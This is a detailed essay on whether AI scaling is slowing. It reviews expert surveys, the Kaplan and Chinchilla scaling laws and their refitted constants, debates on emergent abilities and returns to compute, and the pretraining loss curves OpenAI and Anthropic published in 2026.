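Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* was more careful than most. It concluded that the returns to bigger pretraining runs were falling, which is different from deep learning as a whole hitting a wall, and that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, might offer another way forward if companies could afford to run it. It also noted that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals and so stood to benefit if people believed that scaling was over. Its conclusion about scaling has held up better than Marcus's. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5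 in February 2025, and by then the industry's attention had moved to reasoning models.

### What AI researchers said when asked

The most quoted evidence that experts side with the critics is the survey in the AAAI panel report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI topic, and people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose it.

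The wording of the question matters more than the sample. Someone who expects present methods to reach AGI with a few years of ordinary improvements could honestly answer "unlikely", because the question mentions only scaling up, which makes it close to a question about the strict version. The meaning of "current AI approaches" was also changing, since o1 had only just appeared when the panel was at work. And "AGI" has no agreed meaning, as Francesca Rossi, who led the study, says in Brodsky's *Beyond big models*.

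News reports changed the question again. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% doubted the scaling up of large language models, a narrower category than all current approaches. On the separate question of whether neural networks alone would be enough, RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% said no. They in effect rejected the broad version, which LeCun and Sutton accept. On a third question, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic. It isn't clear how to measure half, or whether a network that calls a calculator counts as working alone.

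In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and writing prize-worthy novels, and a 28% chance to slow progress, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). That post also disputes whether the wording and framing of the scenarios allow such a reading. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how people built it, so an expert could expect rapid progress with or without new methods.

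### What would prove the critics wrong

The table below lists the tests that Chollet and Patel named, along with other observations that would count against each argument as its author stated it.

| Critic | Versions of the claim denied | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | All three, unless a network that uses software tools counts as purely neural | A network without symbolic tools that is as reliable as a careful person |
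| LeCun | Strict, and middle where it means language models | A model trained mainly on text that can run a household robot |
| Chollet | Strict; the others depend on whether written reasoning counts as program search | Nobody can invent puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI |
| Sutskever | Strict, and probably middle | A present-day kind of model that learns a new skill from as little practice as a person |
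| Sutton | Strict and middle | A model with fixed weights that keeps up with a changing job for years |
| Patel | Strict, and in 2025 probably middle | AI that learns an office job as easily as a person, with no new way of learning |

Patel's predictions were the most useful to a forecaster because they had dates. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Chollet's test has no date, and he keeps releasing harder versions. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents, and a planned fourth version is meant to test open-ended invention. Each version produces scores that could count against his view, though critics say he is moving the goalposts.

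In 2022 Marcus also named a specific test, in which a model is given the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer "I wore gloves", and has to recognize that the answer means no. The best model got 80.6%, and size made little difference for most models. Marcus wrote that a ceiling of about 80% on even one important task might be the end for scaling. His more recent argument is much harder to refute, because he takes a model's failure as showing the limits of neural networks and its success with the help of tools as vindicating hybrids.

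No benchmark result could refute Sutskever's claim that something important will stay missing, because he expects the scores to keep rising. Few could refute LeCun's. If a household robot ran on a transformer trained on text and then on video, for example, he could say that the video had given it a world model. Both may still be right, but a forecaster can't do much with their arguments until somebody attaches a measurement, such as the number of hours of practice a model needs to learn a skill that a person learns in ten.

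## Scaling laws and what they predict

Supporters of scaling have a precise measurement for one part of their claim. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the training compute. It bears most directly on the strict version of the claim, because it describes a single recipe at increasing scale. Companies also use scaling laws to choose a model's size before their largest training run, which they can usually afford only once.

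### How researchers make one

Researchers first fix the architecture, the mix of text and the training procedure. They train dozens or hundreds of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and measure each one's loss. Then they plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply the value by equal factors. The points usually fall close to a straight line, which means loss follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the loss is 4.0 with one unit of compute and 3.6 with ten, a power law predicts 3.24 with a hundred and 2.92 with a thousand. Finally, they extend the line to the size of the run they are planning.

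The points used to fit a scaling law have to come from well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each step in gradient descent. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the line appeared, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. So a scaling law describes the best performance a recipe can reach at each size, and a poorly tuned training run can do much worse.

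### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the most influential early scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in each of three inputs as long as the other two were plentiful, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

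If this law held indefinitely, the loss would fall toward zero. That is impossible because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, and nobody can always guess which. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and they also found that their equations contradicted each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They advised putting most new compute into bigger models and increasing the text only slowly, but beyond that point the models would have had too little text to reach the predicted loss. They wondered whether transformers would by then have extracted all the reliable information in language.

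The weak part of Kaplan's work was the advice that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

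DeepMind then tested its law on a large model. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the new law, the best use of the same compute was a model about a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tasks and needed less compute to run. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Several laboratories had followed a smooth, well-fitted curve and still built models far too big for their compute budgets, which is a reason for caution about any single fit.

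### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula that most later work has kept:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the training data is finite. A and B determine how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms sum to the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

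The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the position and colour of the dots in one of its graphs, then fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changed the data penalty by about 13%. With the original constants, the formula gave an optimum of around 70 tokens per weight, though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted formula gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods of analysis.

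### How far ten times the compute goes

Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and roughly four to trace the error back and work out the adjustments. So compute, C, is about 6ND, and on a fixed budget a bigger model has to train on less text. The best split is the one where making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. In symbols, that is

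αA/N^α = βB/D^β

As the budget grows, the two sides have to stay equal, so both penalties must shrink by the same factor. Suppose compute grows by a factor c, model size by n and text by d. Then nd = c, and n^α = d^β. Solving these gives n = c^(β/(α+β)), and each penalty shrinks by a factor of n^α. The reducible loss therefore follows a power law of its own:

L − E = K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The constant K depends on the other four. The table shows the results of this calculation for both sets of constants. Its last two rows use Chinchilla's compute budget with the optimal split under each set.

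| | Original constants (2022) | Refitted constants (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's budget | 1.92 | 1.97 |
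| Total loss at ten times that budget | 1.85 | 1.92 |

With the refitted constants, the loss of a model like Chinchilla corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely next tokens. At the irreducible minimum, there would still be about six. Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss, but less than 3% of the total loss. Both percentages describe the same improvement, so writers can make scaling look good or bad by choosing which one to report.

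### What the formula leaves out

A scaling law's constants apply only to the training recipe and text used to fit them. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that some of their constants would change if they split words into tokens differently, so losses from different laboratories are often not comparable. A better optimiser or cleaner text produces a new curve with new constants, and the old curve can't be used to predict when someone will find such an improvement. A scaling law alone therefore can't support a forecast under the middle version.

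The floor, E, is also uncertain. Its original and refitted values differ by 0.12 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), although both come from largely the same experiments. At Chinchilla's scale, the total reducible loss under the refitted formula is only 0.16 nats, so a small error in the floor can cause a large error in the estimated room for improvement.

Fitted curves can also be wrong beyond the range of the experiments. Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of the difference arose because fitting programs had not found the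 best fit, but in an artificial example two nearly optimal fits still differed by a factor of 75.

This is compatible with the best forecast on record, because the loss curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large one in compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for a family of models called Delphi, describes a prediction that the developers registered before training their largest model. Using runs with at most a 300th of that model's compute, they predicted its final loss to within 0.2%. But on the refitted Chinchilla curve, starting from Chinchilla's budget, a 14-fold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 3%. A forecaster can therefore predict a planned model's loss almost exactly and still badly misjudge the compute needed to reach a chosen loss.

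The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that on Delphi's seven largest runs, the developers' forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149. One weakness of the formula may be that it adds the two penalties together. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that lets them interact, as Kaplan's formula did. On one set of experiments, this cut the error for larger models by about two-thirds but barely improved the most distant predictions.

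### Where the exponents come from

A good theory of the exponents would make it safer to extend the curves, and might show how to make them steeper. The two main kinds of theory differ on whether the exponents come from the text or from the network.

Most researchers have looked for an explanation in the text. A few patterns in language are very common and most are rare, so a model that learns the common ones first needs more and more text for each further gain. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to predict the data exponent with no adjustable parameters. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of text to tell a weak correlation from chance. More text therefore lets it use longer context. The team measured how fast the correlations fade with distance and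 how much prediction improves with longer context, then calculated the exponent from those two numbers. It matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on simple stories and Wikipedia articles. The experiments were small, and the theory covers only the case where the amount of text limits performance.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come mainly from the network. They identify the most important cause as softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the error signal passing back through softmax becomes very weak, which slows learning in a predictable way. Their theory gives exponents of one-third for both text and model size, and so one-sixth for compute. Halving the reducible loss would then take 64 times the compute, which falls between the two figures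 in the table. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same one-third exponent in toy models with softmax in their middle layers, where transformers use it for attention.

If Liu and Gore are right, changes to the text or to details of the architecture alter A and B but not the exponents. Companies could keep making training cheaper by some factor, but making the curve steeper would require a more basic change to the network. If the exponents instead come from the text, choosing different text might be enough to make the curve steeper. The question is still unsettled. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a law for a model that predicts each word from only the one before it, but still describes first-principles explanations as limited "even in simple settings".

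### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the economy, where a smooth growth curve does not show which inventions produced the growth.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argues that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, even with a perfect scaling law for loss, people could not foresee what the next model could do, including anything dangerous.

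In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. As the model steadily improves, its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with measures that give partial credit. They accepted that some genuine jumps might exist, and the 2025 paper reports abrupt changes during the training of small models.

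The reply explains many of the jumps, but they still matter in practice. Someone who asks for a ten-step calculation wants all ten steps right, and the model goes from useless to useful over a fairly short range of compute. The reply does make the change easier to anticipate, because a researcher who tracks the model's success on each step can notice progress while the test score is still zero. Researchers can also look for early progress by giving the model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) fits laws to such success rates and finds that the number of attempts affects how well the laws extend to models trained with more compute.

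### Predicting test scores

To forecast a model's test score, researchers usually predict its loss from its compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into a score. Delphi's developers used a version of this method to forecast results in general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The method is weakest in the middle of the curve, where the score rises steeply. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the exercise on the Delphi models and finds that small errors in the predicted loss produce large errors in the predicted accuracy.

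Scores on some tests don't follow an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which scores level off as models grow, and others on which they get worse. Its method trains a neural network to predict scores from a model's results so far and its loss on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. This improvement is useful for planning a training run, but a network trained on past models gives little insight into why a score rises and may be a poor guide to abilities that no past model had.

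Results are better under tighter conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), partly done at Apple, predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. When the ratio of tokens to weights was fixed, a simple power law fitted the scores on several popular benchmarks.

All of this assumes that two models with the same loss have much the same abilities, and the evidence on that conflicts. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to ability if the pretraining data stay the same, even when the architecture and the way of splitting words into tokens change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Hong Liu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models with nearly identical loss performed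 substantially differently on tasks. Loss may be a good guide for comparing versions of one laboratory's model but a poor one for comparing different companies' models. Later training stages further weaken the link between loss and ability, as with GPT-4o and o3.

### Are the returns to scale bad?

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the laws have held remarkably well, but in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) he calls this "poor but predictable scaling". With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. People would expect a clear improvement in almost anything given 70 times the resources. In his view, better methods don't fix the problem, because they divide the compute needed by about three each year without changing the exponent.

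The million-fold figure is misleading, though. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it is the increase in compute needed to halve "this error that's remaining", but Kaplan's law has no floor, so its remaining error includes a great deal of uncertainty that no model could remove. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the error that a model could still remove takes 49 or 88 times the compute. Halving the total loss would be impossible with any amount of compute, since the floor accounts for 1.82 of Chinchilla's 1.97 nats. None of these figures measures how much more useful the model becomes. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line and takes this as a sign of even worse returns, but a floor alone would produce a bend.

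His main point still holds after the correction. Each equal step takes several times more compute than the one before, so steady progress needs budgets that keep multiplying. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, or twelvefold if better methods count as extra compute. Halving the reducible loss takes around three years at the first rate and less than two at the second. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, draws the natural conclusion that scaling can continue at an acceptable cost only if hardware, software and methods keep getting more efficient. Anyone who expects steady progress from scaling is therefore close to holding the middle version.

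The standard reply is Branwen's argument that small reductions in loss late in training can matter a lot. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares this to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down a flight of stairs, and such actions make up most of life. People differ in the rare choices with large consequences, where one mistake among millions of decisions can put someone in prison. The comparison makes it plausible that late gains are valuable but can't show how valuable, and some of the last reducible loss probably reflects trivia.

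Ord agrees that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do, so the remaining disagreement is about money. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West pointed to OpenAI graphs in which compute and revenue both tripled each year, and suggested that the value of AI might be rising as fast as its cost. Ord answered that revenue growth could instead be driving compute growth, because a company with more revenue can afford more chips. He doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue. A few years of compute and revenue rising together can't show which explanation is right, but under either one a company could keep paying steeply rising costs as long as its revenue kept up.

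By February 2026 Ord was neutral on whether the pretraining laws would continue to hold. He expected the practical benefit of adding more chips to weaken, and thought it might matter about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He allowed that a new way of using compute could emerge in time, as has happened before. He also said that this kind of scaling was already becoming less effective for pretraining, which fits poorly with the faster fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 unless most of that fall came from better methods. But he expected an appreciable slowdown in AI progress only from 2027 onwards, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

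## What the leading laboratories' pretraining records show

Most published scaling laws come from models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Until late 2026, outsiders could mostly only guess how quickly the leading commercial models were getting better at prediction. On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to train models below certain losses until they can monitor AI behaviour better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but ranks it below other ways of slowing down.

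### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI tested each base model, the network as it is straight after pretraining, on the same set of code from its own codebase, held out of the training data. Private code is a sensible choice because public tests tend to spread across the web and end up in the next model's training data. But OpenAI admits that the set is small, and it does not directly measure performance on prose.

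The values in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
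| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The loss fell by only about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. Mowshowitz dates the end of this standstill to GPT-5.3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.14 below o3's.

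Pachocki links some of these losses to abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. But he linked the mathematics to that loss only after seeing the results. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast is also too vague to be proven wrong unless he says which abilities he means.

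### METR's two lines

Cotra and Denain estimated the sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The fit was best with the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. They left the unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The sevenfold figure is imprecise because only some of the 13 models came out after the break, and each of those has a large effect on the second line. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, though even a fourfold speed-up would be a large change.

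Forecasts depend heavily on which rate continues. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate, and 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68. So OpenAI's next few base models should show fairly soon whether the break started a lasting trend.

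METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so OpenAI's models did not necessarily become more capable seven times as fast. We might have expected such a break if loss tracks intelligence even partly.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, and that improving at this can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. Both indices let models write at length. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's models first improved mainly in their use of long reasoning and later mainly in prediction, while the scores rose steadily throughout. They published this as a hypothesis in a type of note that METR reviews less than its full reports. The hypothesis fits what happened with o1 and o3, but a separate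 measure of how well each model uses its tokens would make it more convincing.

### Could extra compute alone have done it?

OpenAI's curve got steeper, whereas a scaling law predicts that it would slowly flatten with a fixed recipe and steadily growing compute. If OpenAI's pretraining runs grew fourfold a year from 2022 through 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, each fourfold increase lowered the loss by 0.022. At that rate, lowering it by 0.156 in a single year with a fixed recipe would take about seven fourfold increases, a factor of roughly 16,000. The true requirement would be higher, because under a scaling law each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in compute. No company can expand its data centres nearly that fast.

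The weak point is the assumption that OpenAI's pretraining runs grew fourfold a year. A nearly flat loss could simply mean that the company had stopped training bigger base models for a while. The scaling formula gives a way to drop the assumption. If the reducible loss falls as compute rises, with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, then moving from a loss of L₁ to L₂ requires compute to grow by a factor of

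((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/0.178)

Pachocki lists the unknown floor, E, as one of the difficulties with using loss as a measure. OpenAI has already trained a model with a loss of 0.73, so E must be lower, possibly far lower. The exponent also comes from web text and may be wrong for code. The table starts at a loss of 0.90 and applies METR's slower rate for one year, then the faster rate for a second year.

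| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in compute needed at the pre-2026 rate | Yearly growth needed at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 100-fold |

The first row is conceivable, since a company that had neglected pretraining for three years might well increase its largest run sixfold in one year. The other rows are much harder to believe.

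GPT-4.5 also casts doubt on the first row. OpenAI built it as a big step up in size, and its loss was about 0.034 below GPT-4's. A fixed recipe would have needed only 1.4 times GPT-4's compute for that improvement with a floor of 0.3, and only 1.9 times with a floor of 0.6. If GPT-4.5 used far more compute than that, scaling reduced loss by less than these constants imply, and scale alone could hardly have produced the much larger fall in 2026. A change in how OpenAI split text into tokens may make the comparison with GPT-4 less reliable, but the fixed-recipe explanation still looks unlikely.

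### What else could explain the break

There are at least six candidates, and several could be true at once. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI went back to training bigger models | The new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, and the fall slows once model size has caught up |
| OpenAI applied a backlog of research at once | One large drop, followed by something like the old rate |
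| Algorithms are improving faster | The same loss takes less compute each year, and the faster fall continues |
| The training data became more like the test code | Loss falls much less on other kinds of text |
| AI systems speed up the research | The fall stays fast or gets faster, at every company with similar AI tools |
| The break is an artefact of measurement | It disappears when OpenAI measures every model in the same units on a larger set of text |

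The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a backlog of research combined with bigger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By gw's account, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing is also consistent with this, since perhaps five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

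gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. That seems right. It accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall without supposing that research itself got any faster. But it can accommodate a drop of almost any size, and it gives no date by which the backlog should run out.

The effects of bigger models and better algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts layers might let a small training run use 10% less compute but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If OpenAI spent two years collecting methods of this kind without training a much larger model, it would have seen little benefit until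 it scaled up, and then a large one all at once. That gain would depend on both the methods and the added compute, so it could not easily be divided between them.

#### Is AI research speeding itself up?

METR's report on Anthropic is the best public evidence for the explanation based on AI-assisted research. The estimate that progress roughly doubled ranges widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). But this estimate is for overall capability at a different company.

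The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance explains even Anthropic's faster progress. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. If AI assistance caused both changes, it would be odd that OpenAI's came when coding agents were still poor. Perhaps each company got one large gain from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later.

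This is a good reason not to read too much into the capability scores. But companies measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't explain a faster fall in that loss, and OpenAI's break must have some other cause.

Pachocki writes that AI could "conceivably" bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it has brought in mathematics. He therefore probably does not think that such an avalanche caused the fall in 2026. AI tools may still have contributed on a smaller scale by helping OpenAI's researchers write code and run experiments.

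#### The test itself

Coding became one of the most important uses of AI during this period, so OpenAI had good reason to train on more and better code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A model trained on more professional software will predict OpenAI's software better, whether or not it has improved at much else. Using a held-out set rules out plain copying, but it doesn't rule out this effect. OpenAI could check for it by publishing the same models' losses on novels, legal documents or news articles.

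Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible. One specific worry is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O'Shei points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) that the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary affects the loss. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to guess because each contains more text.

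OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published values correct for that. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparent standstill between the two models would hide a real improvement. The slope before 2026 would then be steeper than METR calculated, and the speed-up smaller. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't by itself have produced a break in February 2026. OpenAI would have had to change its tokenizer or its measurement again around then.

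The test set is small, but an unusual file in it would affect every model's loss, so much of the error cancels when comparing models. The small size would matter more if the files happened to contain a lot of what the 2026 models had just learned.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record uses different data and different units. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. The much lower numbers below therefore don't mean that Claude predicts better.

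| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

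This curve has a similar but much gentler bend. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in just over three years, or about 0.020 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year. That is roughly twice as fast, but the speed-up is smaller if one counts only the models Anthropic has released. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It suggests that part of the difference comes from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

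The curve mixes models of different sizes, which makes the exact rate uncertain. The three Sonnet models came from a smaller size class than Opus, so a bigger network may account for some of the fall in loss between early 2025 and April 2026. Opus 5.5 is more informative because it had a lower loss in September than Fable 5 had in June, even though the Opus base model is smaller than the Fable one in Anthropic's current range. The improvement seems to come from method or data rather than size, although Anthropic could also have trained the smaller model for longer.

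Loss fell faster in 2026 at both companies, which use different tests and tokenizers, so an artefact in OpenAI's measurements probably doesn't explain all of the change. The difference in size between the two accelerations also favours gw's explanation. Faster algorithms or AI-assisted research would presumably have helped both companies and might account for something like the doubling at Anthropic, but it would be strange if they had helped OpenAI more than three times as much. It seems more likely that OpenAI was catching up after a poor stretch in pretraining. If so, a forecaster should expect its loss to fall more slowly than 0.156 a year once it has caught up, but perhaps still faster than before 2026.

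### The missing plot

We can't tell how much the extra computing power helped without the plot that Raschka asked for, with training compute in place of dates. Neither company has published one.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, another main contributor to the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Anthropic had a reason to publicise this, because it wants legislators to lower the compute thresholds in AI laws, but the claim also fits with Opus 5.5's low loss. It counts against the strict version at Anthropic, although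 an upper limit for "most" models is too vague to plot even one point on the graph.

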